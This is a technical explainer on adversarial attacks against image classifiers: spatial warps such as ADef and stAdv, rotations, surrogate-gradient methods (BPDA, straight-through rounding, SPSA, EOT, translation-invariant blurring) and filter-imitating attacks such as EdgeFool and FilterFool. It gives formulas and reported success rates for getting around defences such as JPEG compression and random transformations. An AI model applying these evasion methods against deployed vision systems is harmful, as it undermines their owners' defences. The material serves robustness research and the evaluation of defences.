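To first order, the warp reaches f = 0 if the sum of D(u) · τ(u) over all positions equals −f(x). This is one equation with two unknowns per pixel, so it has infinitely many solutions. ADef takes the one with the smallest sum of squared displacements:

τ(u) = −f(x) · D(u) / Σ|D|².

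For the two pixels from before, if the gradient of f is (0.5, −1.0) and f(x) is −0.02, then D is (0.3, −0.05) and the sum of its squares is 0.0925. The displacements are about 0.065 and −0.011 pixel, so nearly all the movement is at the edge.

A field computed in this way can be jagged, so ADef smooths it with a Gaussian filter S, which replaces each displacement with a weighted average of those around it. Smoothing alone would break the equation. ADef therefore applies the filter twice and rescales the result:

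τ = −f(x) · S²D / Σ|SD|².

This still satisfies the equation because S is symmetric, which makes the sum of D · S²D equal to the sum of |SD|².

ADef then warps the image, using interpolation, and runs the classifier on the result. If the label is still correct, ADef computes new slopes and gradients from the warped image and repeats the process. It can also compare several wrong labels in each round and target the one that needs the smallest maximum displacement. If the process stalls exactly on the boundary between two labels, ADef increases the total displacement by 10% or 20%.

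The attack uses the linear pattern ∇x · τ only to find the displacements. It then warps the image instead of adding the pattern to it, so each new pixel value is an average of existing ones and stays within the valid range. The attack doesn't limit the size of the pixel changes. Alaifari and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the classifier was wrong and no point had moved by more than 3 pixels. The table gives the success rate among images that each network had classified correctly, and its averages cover only the successful attacks. MNIST-A and MNIST-B are small digit classifiers, and the other two networks classify ImageNet photographs.

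| Network | Success | Mean largest displacement (pixels) | Mean largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | 99.85% | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| MNIST-B | 99.51% | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| Inception-v3 | 98.94% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-101 | 99.78% | 0.56 | 0.19 |

On Inception-v3, the largest displacement of any point averaged 0.60 pixel, and the attack took about four rounds. The largest change in pixel value averaged 0.20, or about 52/255, which is more than six times a budget of 8/255. These results show that tiny warps could mislead the ImageNet networks of 2018, but not that an additive pattern within the usual budget could do so by imitating the warp.

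Smoother warps were also weaker. Without smoothing, ADef succeeded on 99.12% of images, with a mean largest pixel change of 0.16. With a smoothing filter whose standard deviation was eight pixels, success fell to 67.54%, while the mean largest pixel change rose to 0.37 and the mean largest displacement rose to 1.17 pixels. Some of the drop in success comes from the 3-pixel limit on displacement. Alaifari and colleagues consider this limit rather strict for very smooth warps, because a large area that moves together can look fine even when it moves farther.

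Alaifari and colleagues also attacked digit classifiers adversarially trained with PGD at a budget of 0.3. ADef succeeded on 6.67% of images for MNIST-A and 20.35% for MNIST-B, while PGD succeeded on about 6% for both. Training on additive changes thus gave considerable protection against warps, even though the warps changed pixels by far more than 0.3 on the undefended networks. ADef succeeded more often against copies trained on its warps, on 54% and 45% of images. Alaifari and colleagues wanted to see the same test on ImageNet before drawing a firm conclusion.

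### stAdv: optimising the warp directly

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, did without the linear estimate of the image. Their attack, stAdv, also gives each pixel a displacement, but treats the exact warp as part of the network and optimises through it. If pixel p takes its value from the point (u, v), then

x_adv(p) = Σ x(q) · (1 − |u − u_q|) · (1 − |v − v_q|),

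where the sum runs over the four pixels q around that point. The attack minimises

L_adv + 0.05 · L_flow.

L_adv is the gap between the highest other score and the score of the label that the attacker wants, and stops at zero once that label leads. L_flow adds up how much each pixel's displacement differs from those of its neighbours:

L_flow = Σ_p Σ_q √[(Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²].

The L-BFGS optimiser finds the displacements, using recent gradients to estimate the curvature as well as the slope. The penalty depends on how differently neighbouring pixels move, not on how far they move, so shifting the entire picture by ten pixels would incur no penalty.

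On undefended networks, stAdv produced the target label for at least 99.95% of MNIST digits. For CIFAR10 photographs, it succeeded 98.84% of the time on one network and 99.56% on another. The displacements were largest near edges, as expected from the linear formula. In a photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the movement was on the bike, whether the target label was goldfish, dog or cat.

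Xiao and colleagues showed 93 people pairs of images, each an original photograph beside its warped copy, for two seconds and asked which was more realistic. Over 2,740 answers, people picked the warped copy 47.01% ± 1.96% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The ± 1.96% is about the size of a 95% interval for that many answers, so people probably did favour the originals slightly. Because the question was about realism, someone who noticed a difference but found both pictures plausible would have had to guess.

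The study also had no additive attack for comparison, so it did not test whether people notice warps less than additive perturbations. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) cites it as proof that they do.

Xiao and colleagues then tested stAdv on networks adversarially trained in three ways, all using additive perturbations. The table gives success rates for the networks trained with PGD, at a budget of 0.3 for the digits and 8/255 for the photographs. The Carlini–Wagner attack is additive and searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the network.

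| Network trained with PGD | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 4.4% | 2.96% | 48.38% |
| MNIST, model B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 49.82% |
| MNIST, model C | 2.1% | 0.98% | 28.13% |
| CIFAR10, ResNet32 | 22.8% | 21.4% | 49.19% |
| CIFAR10, wide ResNet34 | 14.9% | 13.9% | 31.6% |

The comparison favours the warp because the additive attacks had to stay within the budget used to train the networks, while stAdv had no such limit. Xiao and colleagues also seem to have computed the images on undefended networks and then shown them to the defended ones, which would make these transfer attacks. Even so, the rates are much higher than ADef's 6.67% and 20.35% on similar digit classifiers, so how well PGD training protects against warps seems to depend a good deal on the attack.

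Blurring images by averaging each pixel with its neighbours in a 3 × 3 square helped less against stAdv than against additive attacks. It restored accuracy to between 45% and 80% for stAdv, depending on the network, compared with around 70% for FGSM and 80% for Carlini–Wagner. When Xiao and colleagues put the blur inside the network and ran stAdv again, nearly 100% of the attacks succeeded.

### Adding a warp to an additive pattern

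Zhang and colleagues combined both kinds of change. They trained a generator to produce one displacement field and one additive pattern that would work on almost any image:

x_adv = warp(x) + δ.

The warp in this formula can't be replaced by a change to δ. A displacement field τ changes an image x by ∇x · τ, so the same field produces a different residual for each image. Because δ is a single pattern added to every image, it can't vary with each image's edges.

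Zhang and colleagues limited the difference between neighbouring displacements to about 0.1 pixel because straight lines in their sample images began to look bent above that. On GoogLeNet, an additive pattern with a budget of 0.04 misled the network on 90.60% of ImageNet images. Adding the warp more than made up for reducing the budget to 0.03, raising the figure to 94.42%. The other three ImageNet networks showed smaller gains. The researchers judged visibility from sample images and L2 distances and did not test it with people.

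### Rotations, translations and the failure of local search

ADef and stAdv can follow gradients because they adjust thousands of displacements, and on photographs, moving pixels by a fraction of their width is often enough to fool the classifier. A rotation has only its angle to adjust, and the angle may have to change a lot before the classifier errs. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tested how well gradients work in this case. It allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR10 and 24 for ImageNet. People would easily notice many of these changes, so the experiment is more about natural-looking images than imperceptible changes.

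They compared three ways to choose the angle and the two shifts. The first took 200 gradient steps from a random start. The second tried ten random combinations and kept the one on which the network did worst. The third searched a grid of 31 angles and five values for each shift, 775 combinations in all. The table shows how often ordinarily trained networks still classified the images correctly.

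| Accuracy | MNIST | CIFAR10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| Gradient steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of ten random tries | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid search | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

Ten random guesses at the angle and shift beat 200 gradient steps on all three datasets. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and shift, they found many low peaks where a search that climbs the loss gets stuck, and on MNIST they also found large flat areas with no slope to follow. The ImageNet network might misclassify an image at one angle, classify it correctly a few degrees further on, and then misclassify it again.

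The row of four pixels helps to explain this. A gradient describes the effect of moving the image by a fraction of a pixel, but a 30° rotation moves the corner of a CIFAR10 image by nearly 12 pixels, across many edges. A search over three parameters also has few directions in which to escape a low local maximum, while PGD on pixel values has thousands.

Rotating an image can also cut off its corners, which might explain the errors. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues placed the images on a larger black canvas so that nothing was cut off, and trained networks on these padded images. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.55% on CIFAR10 and 15.38% on ImageNet.

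Adversarial training on additive changes did not help much here. Under grid search, it raised accuracy from 2.80% to 6.02% on CIFAR10 but lowered it from 26.02% to 1.20% on MNIST. Against gradient steps alone, the adversarially trained MNIST network kept 81.23% accuracy. This gap is a reason for caution about ADef's low success on PGD-trained digit classifiers. ADef also follows gradients, so it may have missed warps that would have fooled them, although it adjusts many more parameters.

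*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search finds the most adversarial rotations and shifts. A finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly more than one of 775. But a grid is practical only for a few parameters. Trying five values for the horizontal and vertical displacement of every pixel in a 224 × 224 photograph would give 5 to the power of 100,352 combinations.

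*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) describes a more efficient search, GeoRobust, which divides the range of transformations into smaller and smaller regions. It needs only the network's outputs, and it is guaranteed to converge on the worst case if there is a fixed limit on how fast those outputs can change.

A spline warp uses more than three parameters but fewer than two per pixel. The attacker moves a few control points, and a smooth surface fills in the displacements between them. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) uses this method instead of additive perturbations to attack systems that recognise targets in radar images, and attributes its more stable optimisation to the small number of parameters.

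*Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports less success with flexible warps when they are used differently, to vary the image while computing a transfer attack. Perspective changes, which have eight parameters and keep straight lines straight, gave an average success rate of 80.7%, while elastic warps stayed below 70% at their best setting. According to the paper, spline warps give unreliable gradients because they bend lines and distort objects.

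Some networks are sensitive even to movements that nobody has optimised. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that a fixed one-pixel change altered the answers of then-current networks about 30% of the time. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) simulated a slight turn of the camera and found that a one-pixel shift significantly changed the representation of about 40% of test images in leading models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2. Networks designed to ignore shifts did better but still failed 11% of the time, because they are designed for shifts in which pixels leaving one side of the picture reappear on the other, whereas in a real photograph new scenery comes into view. Shifman and Weiss's own method brought the failure rate of leading models below 5% but lowered accuracy by about 1%.

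## How is a gradient found when the transformation does not supply one?

Warps have usable gradients, but many other edits don't. Saving a photograph as a JPEG rounds thousands of numbers, and a random crop gives a different result each time. An attacker who wants to optimize through such an operation, or derive a perturbation from it, needs a surrogate gradient. All surrogates are inexact, and some need far more computation than others.

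### Why rounding and randomness break gradients

Take a quantiser with a step of 0.1, which rounds every value to the nearest multiple of 0.1:

Q(x) = 0.1 · round(x / 0.1).

Q turns 0.43, and every other value between 0.35 and 0.45, into 0.4. Its graph is a staircase, with a slope of 0 at 0.43 and an undefined slope at 0.45, where the output jumps to 0.5. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive operations, so a slope of 0 here makes the gradient 0 for every earlier operation.

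One can also estimate a slope by comparing two nearby points, which gives the central difference

[Q(x + h) − Q(x − h)] / 2h.

Suppose a transformation rounds its input to one decimal place, and an attacker estimates its gradient at 0.43 by a central difference with step h. With h = 0.01, both 0.42 and 0.44 round to 0.4, so the estimate is 0. With h = 0.03, 0.46 rounds to 0.5 and 0.40 stays at 0.4, so the estimate is 0.1 / 0.06, or about 1.67. With h = 0.1, 0.53 rounds to 0.5 and 0.33 to 0.3, so the estimate is 0.2 / 0.2 = 1. The estimate of 1 is the most useful to the attacker, because over long distances the rounded value rises as fast as the input.

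JPEG compression contains many staircase functions. *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) examines each stage of the compression. The colour conversion and the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, are both matrix multiplications, so they have well-defined gradients. JPEG then divides the strength d of each pattern by a step size p and rounds the result, and this rounding blocks the gradient. The decoder multiplies by p again, which gives p · round(d/p).

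A random crop may have a usable gradient, but that gradient changes with each crop, so a step that helps against one version of the image may not help against the next. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call these gradients stochastic, and call missing or incorrect gradients shattered. They also describe long chains of repeated computation, in which the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows out of control.

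### The straight-through rule

The simplest surrogate keeps the rounding when computing the output and pretends that its slope is 1 when computing the gradient. At 0.43 it therefore gives 1, like the central difference with h = 0.1. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Hinton and calls it the straight-through estimator. For any operation T that changes an image only slightly, it becomes

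∇ₓ L(T(x)) ≈ ∇L, evaluated at T(x).

The attacker applies the transformation T, computes the classifier's gradient at the transformed image, and uses that gradient to change the original image. This takes hardly more computation than an ordinary gradient.

Suppose that a higher output would raise the loss and that PGD moves the value from 0.43 in steps of 0.01. The first step, to 0.44, doesn't change the rounded output. The surrogate gradient still points upwards, so the value keeps rising, and the output jumps to 0.5 soon after the value passes 0.45. But if the perturbation budget is only 0.01, the value can't go above 0.44, and the attack has no effect however many steps it takes.

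The straight-through gradient treats rounding as if it had a slope of 1, which can be justified by adding random noise before rounding. If the noise is spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, an input of 0.43 rounds to 0.4 in 70% of cases and to 0.5 in 30%, which averages 0.43. The average output equals the input for any other value too, so its slope is exactly 1. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) states more generally that a surrogate gradient approximates the true gradient of a noisy version of the network. The approximation gets worse when the computation after the rounding is strongly curved. With several rounded layers in a row, even the sign of the straight-through gradient can be wrong.

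The rule also doesn't account for what the operation removes. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a method for protecting photos against deepfakes, uses straight-through rounding inside JPEG to move its perturbation into the low and middle frequencies, which survive compression. The surrogate slopes are the same for these frequencies as for the others. Dividing by p and multiplying by p cancel out, as do the DCT and its inverse, so the backward pass is almost the same as it would be without JPEG. Any bias toward patterns that survive compression has to come from the forward pass, which computes the loss on the compressed image.

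### Backward-pass differentiable approximation

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner generalized the straight-through rule into backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA runs the real operation in the forward pass, then replaces it in the backward pass with any differentiable function that gives similar outputs, the simplest being the identity.

The identity can't stand in for a transformation that turns one number into several. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of bits that record which thresholds it exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, so the attacker needs a substitute for each of the ten bits. Athalye and colleagues used the amount by which the value exceeds each bit's threshold, clipped to between 0 and 1. This substitute has a slope of 1 above the threshold and 0 below it.

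BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with true gradients, because each step is slightly inaccurate. The substitute must also be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both directions, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and failed completely against another. *Lossy Image Compression with Compressive Autoencoders* (2017) also kept real rounding in the forward pass, because a decoder trained on the output of a smooth function might learn to invert that function and recover information that rounding would have destroyed.

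Attackers also use BPDA when a gradient exists but takes too much time and memory to compute, as with a diffusion purifier. The attack in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) therefore treats the whole purifier as the identity, which discards all information about how the purifier changes the perturbation. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), PGD with the full gradient always beat PGD with BPDA, though the test used only two images.

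### Smooth replacements for rounding

Another option is to replace the staircase with a curve that has a slope. Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, put a differentiable approximation of JPEG inside the classifier they attacked. Their replacement for rounding is

round(y) + (y − round(y))³,

which has a slope of 3(y − round(y))². They attacked several copies of the classifier at once, each with a different compression level, and raised the success rate against a JPEG-protected classifier by up to 691 times. A ratio that large means that the baseline attack succeeded less than 0.15% of the time in that case.

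*Universally Quantized Neural Compression* (2020) uses a curve with adjustable steepness α:

s(y) = ⌊y⌋ + ½ · tanh(αr) / tanh(α/2) + ½, where r = y − ⌊y⌋ − ½.

⌊y⌋ is y rounded down. The pieces join smoothly, so the slope exists everywhere. For the quantiser with step 0.1, y is x / 0.1 and the output is 0.1 · s(y). The table compares the replacements at x = 0.43.

| Function | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|
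| True rounding | 0.400 | 0 |
| Cubic | 0.403 | 0.27 |
| Soft rounding, α = 2 | 0.425 | 1.12 |
| Soft rounding, α = 10 | 0.402 | 0.35 |
| Soft rounding, α = 20 | 0.400 | 0.01 |

A steeper curve approximates rounding better but brings back the vanishing slope. Its slope at the jump is also very large, about 5 for α = 10. The cubic's slope never exceeds 0.75, but the cubic still jumps at 0.45, and its slope is 0 in the middle of each stair.

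*Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) compares the cubic with a Fourier approximation, which builds the staircase from sine waves. Adding waves improves the overall fit but not the slope. For the usual Fourier series, the slope at 0.43 is 1.62 with one wave, 0 with two and −1.62 with three, so the gradient can point the wrong way.

Another option is to replace rounding with random noise that spans one rounding step. The slope is then 1, but the output is no longer rounded. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) tested noise, the cubic and the straight-through rule for training networks with built-in JPEG quantisation and found that all three hurt performance. Training a network is a harder test of these methods than attacking one, because an attack needs only a direction that raises the loss.

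### AdvDrop: an attack derived from compression

Surrogate gradients can turn compression itself into an attack. *AdvDrop* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) removes detail from an image instead of adding a pattern. There is still a transformation residual, T(x) − x, but T is a form of compression whose settings the attacker chooses.

AdvDrop uses the DCT to convert the image into wave patterns, rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of its step size, and converts the result back into pixels. A larger step size removes more detail. JPEG uses fixed step sizes that suit human vision, while AdvDrop learns its step sizes by following the gradient of the classifier's loss and limits how far they can move from their starting values.

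Suppose one pattern has a strength of 0.43. Rounding changes it to 0.4 with a step of 0.1, to 0.3 with a step of 0.3, and to 0 with a step of 1. The change never exceeds half the step. Because a suitably scaled DCT preserves the sum of squares, this also limits the L2 norm of the residual. In a flat area, all the patterns except average brightness have a strength of about 0, so rounding removes almost nothing.

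The exact gradient with respect to the step size is not always zero, but it can be a poor guide to how the output changes. At a step of 0.1, the output is 4 × 0.1, so its slope is 4. Raising the step to 0.12 increases the output to 0.48, consistent with that slope. At 0.13, however, the strength rounds to 3 steps instead of 4, and the output falls to 0.39. AdvDrop therefore uses soft rounding, adapted from *Differentiable Soft Quantization* (2019), a method for training networks with low-precision numbers. Soft rounding has the same tanh shape as the formula above, and a steepness setting brings it closer to a staircase.

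Duan and colleagues report that classifiers fail on images that have lost only imperceptible details, and that the defences of the time were less effective against these images than against ordinary adversarial ones. This is plausible because a filter can remove an added pattern more easily than it can restore missing detail.

### A learned copy of the transformation

When no formula suggests a substitute, an attacker can train a neural network to imitate the transformation and backpropagate through the copy. The attacker must train a network for each transformation, but needs only examples of the transformation's inputs and outputs, not its code.

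*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) tested how well this works against a defence that puts each image through ten randomly chosen transformations before classifying it. The attacks all used PGD with 40 steps and a budget of 16/255 on 1,000 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-category part of ImageNet, and differed only in the source of the gradient. The table shows the defence's accuracy under each attack, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

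| Gradient | All transformations | Only differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Learned copies (BPDA) | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity for everything | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact where possible, copies elsewhere | 25.24% | – |
| Exact | – | 26.06% |

The learned copies worked less well than the identity rule, which treats a transformation as if it did nothing. Sitawarin and colleagues label the copies "BPDA", as earlier work on this defence had, though they used the identity for a few transformations even in that test. The identity rule is also a form of BPDA, so the result is evidence more against these particular copies than against BPDA as a whole. For JPEG and reduced colour depth, the "exact" gradient is exact only for a smoothed version of the transformation, because Sitawarin and colleagues put the cubic into the defence itself.

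They suggest four reasons for the failure. Each copy had six small layers, so an output pixel could depend only on inputs up to about 11 pixels away, but cropping and enlarging a 224-pixel image moves content much farther. Training may also have stopped at a poor solution. The copies learned from untouched photographs but processed partly transformed ones during the attack. And because the gradient passes through several copies in a row, one bad copy can ruin it.

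Another difficulty is that the copies may not be accurate enough. All had a reported mean squared error below 0.01, but an error of 0.01 means a typical mistake of 0.1 per value, or about 25/255, which is larger than the attack's whole budget. Even a much smaller error would not guarantee accurate gradients, because one function can stay close to another while rising where the other falls.

### Finite differences and SPSA

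An attacker can estimate the gradient without backpropagation by changing the input and measuring how the loss changes. This works when the attacker can inspect neither the transformation nor the classifier. The direct method computes a central difference for each pixel value, but a 224 × 224 colour photograph would need 301,056 runs of the classifier for one gradient.

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA, changes all values at once. In the version in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), the attacker draws a list v of random +1s and −1s and computes

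ĝ = v · [L(x + c·v) − L(x − c·v)] / 2c.

This takes two runs regardless of the image size. If the loss is roughly linear, the difference quotient is the sum of all the slopes, each multiplied by its random sign. Multiplying by v_i restores the sign of slope i and leaves the others with random signs, so they cancel on average. The attacker repeats this for n random lists and averages the estimates.

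If all 150,528 slopes are equal in size, a single estimate of each slope has a random error about 388 times the size of the slope itself. Averaging 8,192 estimates reduces the error to about 4.3 times the slope, so the estimated sign is right about 59% of the time. A signed step can then make some progress, but much less than with the true gradient. For a CIFAR10 image, which has 3,072 values, the sign is right about 95% of the time with the same number of estimates.

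*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) ran SPSA with batches of 8,192 estimates for 40 steps, or about 655,000 classifier runs per image if each estimate takes two. SPSA left an adversarially trained network with 64.9% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for PGD. It was slightly weaker and needed far more computation, but its purpose was to check the gradient. If SPSA had done better than PGD, the gradient would probably have been misleading. Athalye and colleagues also list other warning signs, including a single-step attack beating an iterative one and a very large budget failing to bring success to 100%.

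SPSA still requires a choice of c. If every change is too small to cross a rounding threshold, both runs give the same loss and the estimate is 0, as with h = 0.01 earlier. With a large c, the changes cross thresholds, but the estimate averages over a wide region where the loss may curve.

### Averaging over random transformations

Expectation Over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2017 to make perturbations survive rotation and printing, also deals with random gradients. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker draws n transformations at every step and uses

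(1/n) · [∇ₓL(t₁(x)) + … + ∇ₓL(t_n(x))].

Each step with n draws takes n times as much computation as an ordinary one. The random error shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many draws. If a transformation is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker can combine EOT with BPDA.

Ten draws gave useful gradients for one classifier that randomly switches off some of its units, but they were not enough for the defence that Sitawarin and colleagues built from differentiable random transformations. Standard EOT lowered that defence's accuracy from 89% to only 71%, while the group's best attack lowered it to 6%. More draws did not help standard EOT in a 200-step test, where accuracy was 75% with five draws and 76% with twenty.

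Part of the problem is that EOT computes a separate loss for each transformed copy and averages the losses, while the defence averages its outputs over the copies and then picks a label. Sitawarin and colleagues averaged the logits first and then maximised the gap between the highest-scoring wrong label and the right one. With this change, raising the number of draws from five to twenty lowered accuracy from 71% to 62%.

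They also tried keeping the order of the transformations fixed within each step. This biases the gradient, because the defence uses many different orders, but it makes the estimates less variable. Accuracy under EOT fell from 71% to 51%, so reducing the noise in the gradient can be worthwhile even if it adds some bias.

### Blurring one gradient instead of averaging many

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, found a shortcut for averaging over shifts. They wanted perturbations that would transfer to defended classifiers, which tend to rely on different parts of an image from the surrogate. Their attack therefore maximises a weighted sum of losses over shifted copies:

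Σ_s w_s · L(T_s(x), y),

where T_s shifts the image by s pixels and the weights w_s are smaller for larger shifts. By the chain rule, the gradient of this sum is

Σ_s w_s · T₋s(∇L at T_s(x)).

In words, the attacker computes a gradient for each shifted image, shifts it back and takes the weighted sum. With shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction, this takes 225 gradients. Dong and colleagues then assume that a small shift hardly changes the gradient:

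∇L at T_s(x) ≈ ∇L at x.

All 225 gradients are now the same one, moved to different positions. Averaging shifted copies of a picture blurs it, so the sum becomes

W ∗ ∇L(x),

where W is a grid of the weights and ∗ means convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted sum of its neighbours. A single gradient and a blur replace 225 gradients.

The blur removes fine patterns. On a row of four pixels that repeats end to end, a blur with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ turns the alternating gradient (1, −1, 1, −1) into (0, 0, 0, 0), because each value cancels against its neighbours. The coarser gradient (1, 1, −1, −1) becomes (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). It is weaker but has the same signs, and FGSM and PGD use only the signs.

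A real gradient mixes both kinds of pattern. For example, adding the coarse pattern to twice the alternating one gives (3, −1, 1, −3). Ordinary FGSM would follow the signs +, −, +, −. After blurring, the gradient is again (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), so the attack follows the signs +, +, −, −. This halves the estimated gain on the surrogate, from 8ε to 4ε. The attacker accepts the smaller gain in the hope that other classifiers also respond to the coarse pattern.

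To support their assumption, Dong and colleagues shifted 1,000 images by up to ten pixels and found that the average loss of four networks changed smoothly. This test doesn't show how the gradient changes. If a network were perfectly shift-invariant, its gradient would move with the image. Shifting each gradient back would then give the original gradient, so averaging them would not blur it. The shortcut instead requires the gradient to stay in place while the image moves, which does not follow from shift invariance.

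The evidence for blurring therefore comes from the attack results. With FGSM, a budget of 16/255 and Inception-v3 as the surrogate, blurring raised the average success rate against eight defended classifiers from about 12% to 25%. Success stopped rising once the kernel exceeded 15 × 15 pixels, and weights that decreased with distance worked better than equal weights for all shifts.

### Extending the shortcut to rotation and scaling

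*Improving Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator* (Xiang, Su and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to rotation and scaling. An ordinary blur can't average over rotations, because a rotation moves points far from the centre more than points near it. Polar coordinates describe a point by its angle and its distance from the centre, so a 10° rotation becomes a shift that adds 10° to every angle.

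Scaling is only roughly a shift. Enlarging an image by 5% moves a point 20 pixels from the centre outwards by 1 pixel and a point 100 pixels away by 5. Xiang and colleagues treat this as a uniform shift for small changes. Their estimator blurs the gradient g with a kernel W₁, converts it to polar coordinates with a function P, blurs it with a second kernel W₂ and converts it back:

G = P⁻¹( W₂ ∗ P( W₁ ∗ g ) ).

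The resulting perturbations are smooth and show circular patterns.

Xiang and colleagues also analysed the error from using the original image's gradient in place of the transformed images' gradients. They make three assumptions:

- When the image changes by some distance, the gradient changes by at most c₁ times that distance.
- The average distance between the original image and its transformed versions is at most c₂.
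- The approximate and true average gradients both have a length of at least c₃.

The first two imply that the two average gradients differ by at most c₁c₂. Adding the third gives a limit on the angle between them:

cosine similarity ≥ 1 − (c₁c₂)² / (2c₃²).

If c₁c₂ is a fifth of c₃, the similarity is at least 0.98, so the two gradients point in nearly the same direction. If c₁c₂ is twice c₃, the lower bound is −1, so they could point in opposite directions.

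The bound is probably not tight for real photographs. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that networks with the common ReLU activation violate the first assumption, because their slopes change abruptly. They cite research showing that very large networks are nearly smooth, but that research concerns changes to the weights during training, not to pixels. They also argue that giving large transformations little weight keeps c₂ small, yet shifting even one sharp, full-height edge by a single pixel gives a distance of about 26. The analysis gives conditions under which the shortcut would work but does not show that they hold.

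Combined with momentum and random resizing, the estimator fooled the surrogate on 94.0% of images rotated by up to 30° and scaled by a factor of 0.5 to 1.5, compared with 77.9% for EOT. It generated 1,000 images in 566 seconds, while EOT took 56,580. This comparison somewhat overstates the estimator's advantage, because EOT ran for 50 steps with 50 draws each and the new attack ran for only ten steps. With 50 steps and one gradient per step, the new attack would still need only a fiftieth of EOT's gradients.

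The blur can lower the success rate against the surrogate on unrotated images. With single-step FGSM, it lowered that rate from 79.9% to 63.2%, but raised the rate on images rotated by −30° from 72.6% to 83.0%. PGD took enough steps to make up for the less accurate direction. It still succeeded on every unrotated image, and its success rate at −30° rose from 60.0% to 85.2%.

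## Can a network learn perturbations that look like a photo filter?

FilterFool and its predecessor, EdgeFool, use a network that imitates a photo filter to produce the perturbation itself, rather than to supply a missing gradient. Such networks mislead a known classifier almost every time, and their images stay close to the filtered picture, though that picture may look plainly different from the original.

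### EdgeFool: adversarial detail enhancement

Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *EdgeFool*, started with a filter that makes fine texture stand out. This kind of filter splits a photograph I into a smooth version I_s, which keeps the main shapes and edges, and the remaining details I_d:

I = I_s + I_d.

EdgeFool's network outputs the smooth version. Subtracting it from the photograph gives the details, and a fixed S-shaped curve amplifies them. The curve acts only on lightness, so the colours stay the same. Training minimises

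10 · ‖I_s − I_g‖² + (z_y − highest other score),

where I_g is the output of an ordinary smoothing filter and z_y is the classifier's score for the original label. It stops once the classifier errs and the smoothing error is below 0.0005. The network can therefore influence the final image only through small errors in the smoothing, which the curve then enlarges.

EdgeFool misled ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier, on more than 99% of images. Shamsabadi and colleagues also tried to detect the attack by checking whether lightly filtering the image changed the classifier's output a lot. They set the detector to flag 5% of clean images. With a 2 × 2 median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of a small neighbourhood, the detector flagged 32% of EdgeFool's images and 95% of those from a variant of FGSM. The researchers left a formal test with viewers to future work.

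### From one filter to any filter

FilterFool, which the same researchers released in 2020 and revised in 2022, drops the smoothing step and learns a filter's residual directly. The chosen filter turns the photograph I into I_e, which gives the residual

δ_e = I_e − I.

A small convolutional network receives I and outputs a perturbation δ that should resemble δ_e. The adversarial image is I + δ.

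Shamsabadi and colleagues tested four filters. Linear detail enhancement multiplies the details by α before adding them back, and a nonlinear version uses an S-shaped curve like EdgeFool's. A log transformation stretches the differences among dark values and compresses those among bright ones. Gamma correction raises each value to the power 1/γ, which darkens the image if γ is below 1 and brightens it if γ is above 1.

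These residuals can be large. With γ = 0.5, gamma correction squares every value, so a mid-grey pixel goes from 0.5 to 0.25. This change of 64/255 is eight times a common perturbation budget of 8/255.

The network has about 30,000 parameters, far fewer than the 150,528 values in the image. Its 3 × 3 filters sample pixels at increasingly wide spacing, so each output value can depend on pixels up to about 64 positions away. Training stops when a single image meets the conditions, so the attacker has to fit the network separately to each image. FilterFool is therefore an iterative attack like PGD, but it adjusts a network's weights instead of the pixels.

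To keep δ close to the filter's residual, training uses a structure loss:

L_str = ‖δ − δ_e‖² + 0.01 · (1 − SSIM(δ, δ_e)).

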